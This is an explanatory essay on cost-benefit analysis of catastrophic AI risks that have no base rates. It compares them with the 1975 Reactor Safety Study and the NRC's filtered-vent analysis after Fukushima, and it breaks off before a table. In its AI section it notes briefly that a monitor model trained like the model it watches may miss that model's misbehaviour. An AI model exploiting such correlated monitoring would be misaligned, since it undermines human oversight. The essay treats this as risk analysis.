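# Cost-benefit analysis of AI risks without base rates, compared with nuclear and pandemic regulation

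## What cost-benefit analysis needs and what AI risks lack

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge a proposed rule by comparing its benefits with its costs, both measured in money. In the United States, Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires federal agencies to conduct such an analysis for any rule with large economic effects. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees this work, explains how to do it in its guidance document, Circular A-4.

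Most of the benefit of a safety rule is the harm it prevents. Analysts value that benefit by multiplying the probability of the harm by its size, and they usually take the probability from records, such as crashes per million miles. Some of the worst harms people fear from AI have no such record. Nobody has used an AI model to kill thousands of people with a biological weapon, and no AI system has escaped its developers' control with catastrophic results.

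Nuclear safety and pandemic policy are the obvious comparisons for AI because regulators in both fields have spent decades quantifying the risks of rare disasters. The contrast with AI is easy to overstate, since nuclear regulators also began without a record of accidents, and the officials who oversee research on dangerous pathogens still have no agreed record of pandemics that started with a laboratory-made pathogen. How much AI differs from these fields depends on what cost-benefit analysis needs.

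### An invented rule

Suppose a country has 1,000 fuel depots, and there have been 100 explosions at them in the past twenty years. On average, an explosion kills two people and destroys $10 million of property. A regulator proposes that every depot fit an automatic shut-off valve.

The regulator first needs the probability of the harm without the rule. A thousand depots over twenty years make 20,000 depot-years, so 100 explosions in that time amount to one per 200 depot-years, or five a year across the country. OMB (2003) tells agencies to measure against a "no action" baseline, meaning the world as it will be if they don't act, and to allow for technology that would have changed anyway. If half the depots were going to buy valves regardless, the regulator could credit the rule only with the effect of valves at the other half. This example assumes that none were.

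The next step is to estimate the size of the harm. Deaths have no market price, so agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the total that people pay to avoid small risks adding up to one expected death. Economists often infer it from wages. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that adds a one-in-10,000 chance of death each year, the group receives $10 million a year for bearing a risk of one expected death. Most of the estimates that OMB reviewed in 2003 were between $1 million and $10 million, and US practice is now about $10 million. At that value, each explosion does $30 million of harm. The expected loss is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over possible harms, so five explosions a year make an expected loss of $150 million.

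The regulator also needs to know what share of the risk the rule removes. Suppose trials suggest that the valve removes 40 per cent, a benefit worth $60 million a year. The valves cost $600 million at the start and slow down deliveries, which costs customers another $10 million a year. This forgone benefit counts as much as money spent. OMB reminds agencies that slower innovation can also be a significant cost of a rule. For AI it may well be the largest cost, and it is about as hard to estimate as the harm.

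The last input is the discount rate. Money invested today earns a return, and people generally prefer to have good things sooner, so analysts divide a sum that arrives *t* years from now by (1 + *d*)^*t*, where *d* is the discount rate. Put together:

Net benefit = Σ [(*p* × *H* × *r* − *F*) / (1 + *d*)^*t*] − *C*

Here *p* is the expected number of events a year without the rule (for a rare disaster, in effect its yearly probability), *H* is the size of the harm, *r* is the share of risk removed, *F* is the benefits forgone each year and *C* is the cost at the start. The sum runs over every year of the rule's life. If the valves last twenty years, the rule has a net benefit of $144 million at a discount rate of 3 per cent and a net loss of $70 million at 7 per cent. OMB's 2003 guidance has agencies report their results at both rates, so even with excellent data this regulator would find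 that the rule passes at one rate and fails at the other.

### Base rates and reference classes

The figure of one explosion per 200 depot-years is a base rate, meaning how often an event has happened in a known number of comparable opportunities. The rate depends on which opportunities count as comparable. If 80 of the 100 explosions happened at the 200 oldest depots, the rate is one per 50 depot-years at those sites and one per 800 at the others, a sixteenfold difference. An analyst therefore has to start by choosing a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. This is contentious even for familiar hazards. The Congressional Research Service's *Risk Assessment and Regulation in the Federal Government*, an overview for members of Congress, describes finding the probability of an adverse event as arguably the hardest and most controversial part of a risk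 assessment.

Many AI harms have usable reference classes. Banks and police forces record fraud, including fraud with cloned voices, though victims under-report it. Operators of driverless cars record miles and crashes, which analysts can compare with those of human drivers on similar roads. An auditor who suspects a hiring tool of bias can run thousands of applications through it and compare the acceptance rates of different groups. Developers change all of these systems constantly, but the harms are frequent enough that new data accumulate within months of each change. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for these harms, subject to the usual disputes about data.

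The AI risks that lack a base rate are mass-casualty misuse and loss of control, and estimates of their probability depend almost entirely on the choice of reference class. An analyst who classes advanced AI with new consumer technologies will find many precedents, none of which ended civilisation, while one who classes it with meetings between a more capable group and a less capable one will find much grimmer precedents. Both classes are defensible, and nobody has a test for choosing between them.

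### What a clean record proves

Years of AI use without a catastrophe are some evidence about the base rate. If every trial carries the same independent chance *q* of catastrophe, the chance of *n* trials in a row without one is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For large *n*, this chance falls to 5 per cent when *q* is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one catastrophe with more than 95 per cent probability, so a record without one rules it out at that level of confidence.

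The bound is weak for small *n*. If developers had released 200 frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) without a catastrophe, the upper bound would be 3/200, or 1.5 per cent per release. At thirty releases a year, that record would be compatible with a 36 per cent chance of catastrophe in the next twelve months. Lowering the bound to one in a million per release would take three million releases without a catastrophe.

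Counting something more plentiful, such as conversations with AI models, would not lower the bound on the expected number of catastrophes. The bound per conversation would be tiny because there have been billions of them, but next year will bring billions more. For any coming period, the bound on the expected number is three times the ratio of future use to past use, whatever the unit. After three years of steady use without a catastrophe, it is one a year, and it is higher if use is growing.

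The weakest assumption here is that the trials are alike. Developers build each new frontier model to do things that the last one could not. A hundred models that could not help anyone design a pathogen are hardly evidence about the first model that can. For that model *n* is 1 at best, and the exact upper bound after a single clean trial is 95 per cent.

Successive models share training methods and safeguards, and if progress comes in small steps, each model should behave much like its predecessor. That justifies giving the clean record of older models some weight. How much weight depends on a judgement about how similar the models are, which the record can't settle.

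Whether a rule is worth its cost can depend on the probability of the harm. Suppose a testing rule for frontier models costs $1 billion a year, including forgone benefits, and removes a tenth of the risk of an attack that would kill ten million people. At $10 million per death, the harm is $100 trillion, so the rule's yearly benefit is $10 trillion times the yearly probability of the attack. If that probability is one in 1,000, the rule's benefits exceed its costs by $9 billion a year. If it is one in 100,000, the costs exceed the benefits by $900 million. The rule breaks even at one in 10,000. Calculating how probable a harm must be for a rule to pay for itself is called break-even analysis. The 36 per cent from the invented record of releases is 3,600 times this threshold, so the record doesn't settle whether the rule is worth its cost.

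Like the probability of an AI catastrophe, the effectiveness of a rule and the value of the lives it would save can be hard to estimate. Engineers can test a valve on a hundred tanks to see how well it works, but nobody can run a trial to find what share of AI catastrophes a testing rule prevents. OMB warns that the value of a statistical life applies only to small risks, not to very large reductions in an individual's risk. The wage studies behind it concern risks of around one in 10,000 a year. A one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills ten million Americans adds about three in 100,000 to the average American's yearly risk, which is small enough for the value to apply. A 10 per cent chance of human extinction is a thousand times larger than the risks in the wage studies, and the extra pay workers want for a slightly dangerous job is a poor guide to what anyone would give up to avoid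 a risk that large.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), using "risk" for a quantity "susceptible of measurement" and "uncertainty" for cases where measurement is impossible. The depot explosions are a risk in this sense. Knightian uncertainty now usually means that people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that some probabilities have no numerical value. His best-known examples, from a 1937 article, are the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time, about which he wrote that "we simply do not know".

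Much real policy falls in between. Under bounded uncertainty, analysts know only that a probability or a benefit lies within a range. They can treat a range of 1 to 2 per cent almost as if it were a risk, but they learn almost nothing from a range of 1 to 99 per cent. They are worse off still when they don't know what the possible outcomes are. When manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, nobody had identified damage to the ozone layer as a possible outcome, so nobody could assign it a probability.

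Some economists reject the whole scheme. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. A regulator who rejects an AI rule, for example, acts as if the risk were below some level. But a probability inferred from a choice need not be a good reason for that choice. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that a political scientist, if pressed, would give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asked whether anyone would contemplate acting on it. Friedman and Savage are right that a number is always available, but whether it deserves any weight depends on what the person who gave it knows.

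Of the two AI harms, a biological attack with AI help is probably a case of bounded uncertainty with wide bounds, because the outcome is familiar and researchers can study several of the steps that lead to it. Loss of control is closer to Knightian uncertainty, with some ignorance mixed in, because nobody can be confident of having listed all the ways it might happen. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022), the legal scholar Daniel Farber distinguishes unprecedented catastrophes, such as runaway AI or climate tipping points, from extremely rare ones, such as global pandemics from novel viruses. He regards the likelihood of both as difficult or impossible to quantify. Still, analysts have at least a few past cases to debate when an event is rare rather than unprecedented.

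### What Circular A-4 tells agencies to do

OMB's 2003 version of Circular A-4 contains instructions to US agencies for such cases. It requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for any rule with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, which means estimating a probability distribution for the rule's benefits and costs. Where data are lacking, agencies can use expert judgement. If scientific uncertainty is too large even for that, they may present separate scenarios without assigning them probabilities. They may also consider postponing the decision until they have better data.

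In the 2003 text, OMB calls worst-case analyses "not usually adequate" because they omit the rest of the distribution and so give no expected value. This guards against agencies justifying any rule by imagining a terrible enough outcome, but it is hard to reconcile with maximin, the policy of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. OMB also has agencies assume risk neutrality unless they can explain why not. A risk-neutral analyst treats a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion. An ambitious AI rule would probably pass the $1 billion mark, and the agency would have to give OMB a probability distribution that nobody has good grounds for drawing.

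OMB's advice on delay also fits AI poorly. OMB says waiting is valuable when it will reduce uncertainty and some of the costs of acting are irreversible, such as money sunk in equipment. But the harm from a catastrophe is itself irreversible, so the same reasoning can favour acting early. The 2003 text tells agencies to analyse the burdens of delay, including harm to public health, but they can hardly quantify those burdens without data on the harm.

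Farber thought the guidance was inadequate. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), a Legal Planet blog post about the same research, describes OMB's advice since 2003 as vague and perhaps behind the state of the art even when it was new. Phillips-Robins's *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022) proposes an amendment to Circular A-4 on catastrophic and existential risks, and an executive order that would require agencies to report on them.

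OMB rewrote the circular in November 2023, and the main changes that bear on catastrophes appear below. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), an analysis from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, is the source for most of them. The long-term discount rates come from a summary on the American Economic Association's website.

| | 2003 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
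| Discount rate | 3 and 7 per cent, both reported | 2 per cent, falling in steps to 1.1 per cent for effects in 2164–2172 |
| Attitude to risk | Risk neutrality by default | No presumption of risk neutrality; a method for counting risk aversion |
| People whose losses count | Mainly US citizens and residents | In some cases also people abroad |

The change in discount rates matters less for AI than for climate policy, at least if the catastrophe would come soon. A loss ten years away keeps 51 per cent of its value at a rate of 7 per cent and 82 per cent at 2 per cent. That difference is small compared with the error in the probability of catastrophe, which might be a factor of a hundred. Over a century the rate becomes decisive, because a loss of $1 trillion shrinks to about $1.2 billion at 7 per cent but only to $138 billion at a flat 2 per cent. Anyone who wants to count the generations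 that an extinction would prevent therefore has to settle the discount rate first. LawAI, a legal research institute that commented on the draft of the 2023 version, wanted OMB to consider a rate of zero for irreversible harms. It argued that the usual case for discounting assumes a resource that people can invest and grow, which they can't do with a resource that is gone for good. LawAI also pointed out that the British government's discount rate already includes an allowance for the probability of a catastrophe that would wipe out the returns from every policy. This allowance raises the rate, so the future counts for less.

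Dropping risk neutrality makes a bigger difference. The 2023 version values a gamble at its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that people would accept in its place. It assumes that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, with an elasticity of 1.4, so someone whose income has halved values an extra dollar about 2.6 times as much. If a country has a 1 per cent chance of losing half its consumption, a risk-neutral analyst would value avoiding that risk at 0.5 per cent of consumption, while the certainty-equivalent method gives about 0.8 per cent. If the possible loss is nine-tenths, the figures are 0.9 and 3.7 per cent. As the possible loss approaches all consumption, so does the amount worth paying to avoid it, however small the probability, and the formula stops being useful. Even for smaller losses, the analyst still has to supply the probability.

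The draft had also included a footnote encouraging analysts to consider whether a rule involving catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. LawAI welcomed the footnote and asked OMB to go further by setting a minimum time frame for every analysis and clarifying that "important" and "likely" effects include very low-probability catastrophes.

The 2023 version of Circular A-4 took effect for proposed rules in March 2024. In January 2025 the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text, which OMB did by memorandum on 12 February. Dudley's *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) confirms the rescission. OMB's director, Russell Vought, then restored the 1992 version of the companion circular on discount rates for federal programmes in *Rescission and Reinstatement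 of Circular No. A-94* (2025). The White House's list of OMB memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, contains no later change to Circular A-4, so a federal agency that analyses an AI rule in 2026 works from the 2003 guidance.

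## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study: estimating an accident that had not happened

When the US government set out in 1972 to estimate the probability of a nuclear meltdown, it had no base rate either, because no reactor of the kind American utilities were building had ever melted its fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its document number, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. This method estimates the chance of a rare accident from the failure rates of the parts and steps that lead to it. Reactors have since melted down, so we can check roughly how well the method worked.

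### Why the government wanted a number

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian (Wellock, 2021), traces the study back to 1957, when scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts, who put the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), but it admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. A mid-1960s update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown.

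The AEC tried to estimate the probability of these accidents. One contractor concluded from sparse operating data that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years. Another estimate, based on judgement, some failure data and block diagrams, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The two results differed by a factor of at least 200,000, and the AEC published neither.

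For years the AEC could tell critics that the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, would hold the radioactivity whatever happened inside. In 1966 experts reviewing new plants realised that a large reactor's molten fuel might break through the building. From then on the case for nuclear safety depended on meltdowns being improbable, and a senator, the new Environmental Protection Agency and anti-nuclear lawyers all pressed the AEC for evidence that they were.

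The AEC turned to Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stephen Hanauer, the agency's technical adviser, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The agency's leaders hoped for a reassuring result, and they approved the full project in May 1973 after Rasmussen gave them a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. The 1974 draft put the chance of any core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year. The two figures describe different events, since most melts would do little harm outside the plant, but Wellock thinks the result shocked people who had thought of meltdowns as one-in-a-million events. The method's ability to produce a result its sponsors didn't want counts in its favour.

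### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team of about 60 people spent three years on the study. They chose two plants that were about to start up, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and drew two kinds of diagram for each.

An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and traces what could happen next. At each safety system, the tree splits into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails. Four systems give 2^4 = 16 paths, though analysts can prune some of them. For example, if the electricity fails, the pumps that need it fail too, so the tree doesn't have to branch there. The frequency of each remaining path is the frequency of the initial failure multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path.

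Take an invented plant that loses power from the grid once every ten years. Its backup generators fail on one in 10,000 of the occasions when the plant needs them. If they do fail, the operators have a few hours to restore cooling before the fuel melts, and one time in ten they don't manage it. The frequency of a core melt by this path is:

0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.000001 per reactor-year

That is one in a million reactor-years. The figure for the backup generators comes from a fault tree, which starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose the plant has two diesel generators, either of which could run the pumps. A generator may fail to start (six times in 1,000), its control circuit may fail (three in 1,000) or it may have no fuel (one in 1,000). Any of these would stop it, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate and adds the probabilities, which gives one in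 100. The plant loses all backup power only if both generators fail, so the analyst joins the generators with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities, which gives one in 10,000. In a real fault tree, the analyst keeps breaking failures down into their causes until reaching parts with known failure rates.

The team added up the probabilities of the paths that ended in a melted core and estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team then estimated deaths by combining the possible releases of radioactivity with data on weather and population around reactor sites. By its estimate, the most likely kind of core melt would kill nobody in the short term. An accident that killed 1,000 or more people within about a year had an estimated probability of one in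 100 million per reactor-year.

Reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the 3/*n* rule for records with no accidents, that excluded only rates above 1.5 per cent per reactor-year. The estimate in WASH-1400 was 300 times lower, so it depended almost entirely on the fault and event trees and their input data.

### Data and judgement

A few hundred reactor-years of operation provided too little data to estimate even the failure rates of most pumps and valves. The team therefore borrowed data from fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants, where similar parts work in similar conditions, and raised the rates for parts that would have to survive radiation or hot steam. It gave most rates a range in which the highest value was 10 or 100 times the lowest. A computer then drew random values from these ranges to estimate the uncertainty in each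 whole system's failure probability.

Where data were lacking, the team relied on engineers' judgement. A group of seven led by the physicist Harold Lewis, which the NRC had set up to review the study, defended this practice in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). They compared the engineers to experienced horse-racing handicappers, whose odds match race results closely over time. They also pointed out that the engineers had judged only single steps, mostly of familiar kinds, and that nobody had supplied a subjective probability for a core melt as a whole. The reviewers were more worried about judgements of unfamiliar events, such as the bursting of a nuclear pressure vessel, of which nobody had any experience.

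The team left sabotage out of the total because it had no data and found no convincing way to estimate the probability that someone would attempt it.

### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures is correct only if the failures are independent. In the invented plant, suppose one in ten generator failures has a cause, such as a flood, that also disables the other generator. Both generators then fail on about one demand in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, and core melts by this path become about ten times as frequent. A third generator would hardly help if the same flood could reach it.

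Rasmussen's team knew this and looked for shared causes at every stage, but not always well. One calculation estimated how often three neighbouring control rods, which have to slide into the core to stop the chain reaction, would all fail together. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts, so if the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in 100 had a cause that stopped all the rods, they would fail together once in a million. The team multiplied these two probabilities, took the square root and got one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound of one in a trillion was absurd, and an ordinary average of the two probabilities would have been about 500 times higher than the team's answer.

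On 22 March 1975, while the study team was finishing its work, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that should have been independent. They failed partly because their cables ran closer together than the rules allowed. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and the only water still reaching the reactor came from a pump designed for another purpose. The staff repaired the valves in time.

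WASH-1400 did not identify fire as an important cause of accidents. Its trees also made little allowance for staff improvising well, as they did at Browns Ferry. Because these errors pushed the estimate of one in 20,000 in opposite directions, the reviewers couldn't tell whether it was too high or too low.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Lewis and colleagues were certain, however, that the study's error bounds, a factor of five in each direction, were "greatly understated", though they had no figure of their own to offer. Lewis said on the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that he thought Rasmussen agreed. Even Science Applications, Inc., an industry contractor that defended the study in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, conceded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, although it thought the estimate itself was probably 12 times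 too high.

In cost-benefit analysis, understating the uncertainty can also mean understating the risk. WASH-1400 reported medians, but calculating an expected loss requires the mean. The study mostly used log-normal distributions, which have a long upper tail, so the mean rises as the distribution widens around the same median. If 90 per cent of the probability lies within a factor of five of the median, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If the correct factor is 30, the mean is 8.5 times the median, and the expected loss is more than five times as large even though the median is unchanged.

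The reviewers still called the method "sound" and wanted the NRC to use it more. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the record alone could prove.

The NRC accepted the review on 18 January 1979. In a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. In that summary, the public could read that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. The commission also said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The staff could still use the study's numbers to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a decision.

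Ten weeks later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, which destroyed the reactor. WASH-1400 had found that small coolant leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk of a meltdown, and the reviewers had complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) didn't reflect this in its research and rules. Very little radioactivity escaped, which was also consistent with the study's description of a typical core melt. Wellock writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history for the NRC, that the accident saved the report. The official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and the NRC gradually took it up again.

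The accident at Three Mile Island happened sooner than expected from the study's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a post by Jonah Sinick on the forum LessWrong, estimates operating experience at the time at only 500 reactor-years, which implies a 2.5 per cent chance of a melt by then. Commenters thought the worldwide total was more like 1,000 to 1,500, which raises the chance to 5 to 7 per cent. Sinick also notes that the team had not studied the type of reactor used at Three Mile Island.

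### The estimate against the later record

Reactors have now run for a total of over 20,000 reactor-years, much more than in 1975, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. The cores of five large commercial reactors have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the rate estimated in WASH-1400 and at the edge of its stated margin.

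Other ways of counting give other rates:

| What counts as an accident | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major releases of radioactivity (Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 2 | 20,000 | 1 per 10,000 |
| Sites with a core melt (Fukushima counts once) | 3 | 20,000 | 1 per 6,700 |
| Large reactors with a core melt | 5 | 20,000 | 1 per 4,000 |
| The same, plus partial melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan and twice at Saint-Laurent in France | 8 | 20,000 | 1 per 2,500 |
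| Core melts at US light-water reactors | 1 | Over 4,000 | Less than 1 per 4,000 |

How much this damages the study depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. If the true rate were one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of five or more independent melts in that time would be about 0.4 per cent. But the melts at Fukushima were not independent. An earthquake cut off the grid, a tsunami flooded the backup generators, and the operators could not restore cooling in time. This is the path from the invented example, with a shared cause. If Fukushima counts as one accident, there have been three in total, and the chance of three or more is about 8 per cent. The record suggests, but does not prove, that the estimate was too low.

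These reactors also may not all belong in one reference class. The Chernobyl reactor had no American-style containment building. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) describes how designs have become safer from one generation to the next, which is a reason not to pool old plants with new ones. Rasmussen's team warned against applying its results beyond 100 reactors and about five years, because it expected later plants to be safer. The fairest test is therefore the US light-water reactors in the last row, but they have too little operating experience to show whether the study was right. If it was exactly right, they had about an 18 per cent chance of at least one melt by now.

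People who publish such rates often mix their classes. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers calculated one meltdown per 4,600 reactor-years by counting Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the 1957 fire at Windscale. Windscale was a British reactor that made plutonium for weapons, but the institution used the operating years of civil power reactors. Researchers at the University of Sussex and ETH Zurich used a much wider class, more than 200 nuclear accidents of all sizes. They concluded that an accident costing as much as Three Mile Island, about $10 billion, was more likely than not every 10 to 20 years, according to ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*.

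The estimated accident rate also depends on when the accidents are counted. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) tested the study's estimate against the record of US reactors, of all the world's light-water reactors, and of those plus the US Navy's reactors. It concluded that the median could be too low by at most a factor of four. After Fukushima, the physicist M. V. Ramana, quoted in WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, counted severe accidents at five reactors in close to 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 3,000. That rate has since fallen by a quarter because reactors have kept running without another core melt.

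By the counts in the table, the estimate was too low by a factor of between two and eight, or perhaps less if only American reactors are counted. That is a great improvement on the AEC's earlier methods. The NRC later used such estimates to decide whether safety rules were worth their cost, and this one is accurate enough for many of those decisions. The record is a much poorer test of the study's rarer outcomes, because 20,000 reactor-years are too few to check a figure of one in 100 million.

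### Learning from near misses

After Fukushima, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) wrote an NRC report to answer questions such as why regulators still need the trees when there are real meltdowns to count. One reason is that an average over all reactors doesn't show an engineer what to repair. WASH-1400 did, because it found that the largest contributor to the risk of a melt at Surry was a problem with a check valve. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the reactors that had it.

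The trees also let analysts learn from precursors, which are events that complete part of the path to a catastrophe and then stop. Lewis and colleagues urged the NRC to analyse potentially significant precursors as they occurred, and in 1979 the NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. For each event, analysts take the failures that happened as given and use the plant's trees to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. The programme counts the event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million.

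Suppose the invented plant lost grid power and one of its two generators failed, but the other worked. If failures are independent, the chance of a melt from that point was 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The method also works for faults that went unnoticed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency coolant pump found to have been broken for some time. If one of the invented plant's generators was broken for half a year, the chance of a melt in those months was 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 20,000, which is 100 times the normal figure.

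Adding these probabilities and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimated rate of core melts. Twenty precursors in 400 reactor-years, each with a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a melt, would imply one melt per 20,000 reactor-years. A simple count of melts over the same period would probably be zero.

Precursor estimates still depend on the trees for every step that did not happen, and on a judgement about how much of the outcome was luck. For Browns Ferry, Rasmussen's team calculated a one in 300 chance that the fire would have led to a core melt, partly by treating the time at which the last four relief valves failed as random. The valves failed because their shared air supply had run out. Lewis and colleagues explained the mistake by comparing a meteorite that lands within a hundred yards of you with cars that pass within five feet of yours on a two-way street. Only the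 meteorite is a near miss, because where it lands is random, while the cars' drivers are steering.

### What carries over to AI

Rasmussen's team could draw its trees because each plant had a fixed design that engineers understood. Many of the parts had failure records from other industries. A large release of radioactivity physically required melted fuel, so the team could narrow its search to accidents that melted it. Engineers could also calculate the strength of the containment building, which was the last barrier to a release.

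Frontier AI has few of these advantages. Developers replace their models every few months, and nobody can list the parts of a neural network and look up how often each one fails. A publicly available model has no physical shell around it. Safeguards may also share causes of failure. If a developer uses one model to monitor another with similar training, whatever makes the monitored model misbehave may also make the monitor miss it, and multiplying their failure rates would repeat the mistake with the control rods. Catastrophic misuse begins with a person who wants to do harm, a kind of cause that WASH-1400 left out.

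Sinick looked into the study as part of a project on whether we can know what to do about AI, and concluded in *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* that the study had little relevance to that question. Sinick's reasons were that many people were already concerned about reactor accidents, that the problem was highly specific to its field, and that the study made a huge number of small predictions instead of a few important ones. The last reason seems the most serious, because the small predictions made the large one possible, and hardly anyone can make such predictions about AI yet.

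Lewis and colleagues gave the best reply. They thought the method was worth using even without adequate data, because it could still uncover "the topology of accident sequences", or which failures must combine to cause an accident, as long as analysts stated the limits of their knowledge and felt no pressure to produce a number. Much of WASH-1400's practical value was of this kind. Its finding about small leaks and human error remained useful even after the NRC disowned the overall figure.

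An analyst could draw a similar tree for an AI-assisted biological attack, and researchers have begun to build such risk models. In the tree, someone wants to carry out an attack, gets past the model's safeguards, makes the pathogen and releases it. Researchers can test how often a safeguard fails and run trials to measure how much a model helps novices in a laboratory, but they have little data on how many people would try. The tree would at least show which of these uncertainties matters most and give analysts a way to score near misses.

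The reply is weaker for loss of control of AI. The reviewers admitted that no list of accident paths could be proven complete for reactors either, but the people who studied reactors knew that a large release required the fuel to melt. Nobody has found a comparable step that every path to loss of control must include.

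## Filtered vents after Fukushima: a nuclear rule that failed the cost test

By March 2011, when three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, the NRC had been studying accident frequencies for more than 35 years, and the world's reactors had run for close to 15,000 reactor-years. The NRC could therefore do a full cost-benefit analysis of one of the main safety proposals that followed the accident, which was to fit filters to the emergency vents of 31 American reactors. The NRC's staff recommended the filters even though the proposal failed the analysis.

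The 31 reactors have Mark I or Mark II containments, which are related designs. The reactors that melted down at Fukushima had Mark I containments. If the fuel in such a reactor melts, steam and hydrogen build up, and operators have to let gas out before the pressure breaks the containment. At Fukushima, the operators couldn't work the vents properly. The containments failed, and hydrogen leaked into the reactor buildings and exploded.

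In March 2012 the NRC ordered the American owners to fit reliable vents. Opening a vent after the fuel has melted protects the containment but releases radioactive material, most of which a filter would trap. Daly (2013), in *US orders its nuclear sites to upgrade vents*, reported that Japan and much of Europe required such filters. In November 2012 the NRC's staff sent its five commissioners a paper, SECY-12-0157, on whether the United States should do the same. The paper's calculations are in an enclosure, *Evaluation of Options*.

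### The backfit rule

A backfit is a new requirement for a plant that already has its licence. Under the NRC's backfit rule, the staff must show that a backfit would substantially increase public protection and that the increase justifies the cost. The commissioners defined "substantial" in 1993 as "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree".

Under one exception to the rule, the NRC must require any measure the public needs for "adequate protection" and may not consider the cost. The NRC used this exception for the vents it ordered in March 2012. The staff did not use it for the filters, partly because evacuation had kept people's doses low at Fukushima and the NRC had traditionally reserved the exception for protecting health. The filters therefore had to pass a cost test.

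### The sum for one reactor

The staff estimated that accidents in which a filter would help occur at a rate of 2 per 100,000 reactor-years, based on risk assessments of individual plants and engineering judgement. The 31 reactors had an average of 25 years left on their licences, or 775 reactor-years in total, so the estimate implied about a 1.5 per cent chance of at least one such accident across the group.

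The NRC uses the person-rem to value harm to health. A rem is a unit of radiation dose to one person, and person-rems are the sum of the doses to everyone exposed. The total is 1,000 person-rem whether 1,000 people each receive one rem or 10,000 people each receive a tenth of a rem. The staff's simulations gave an expected dose of 10.2 person-rem per reactor-year to people within 50 miles of a plant without a filter, and 2.0 with one. The difference of 8.2 is an average that includes many years with no accident. Dividing it by the accident frequency gives 410,000 person-rem avoided per accident.

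The NRC then valued each person-rem at $2,000. With a discount rate of 3 per cent over 25 years, the health benefit to the public was:

8.2 × $2,000 × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 25)) / 0.03 ≈ $290,000

The staff used the same method for the other benefits. They also repeated the calculation with an accident frequency ten times higher, and with a value of $4,000 per person-rem, which the NRC was considering at the time. The figures below are in millions of dollars per reactor.

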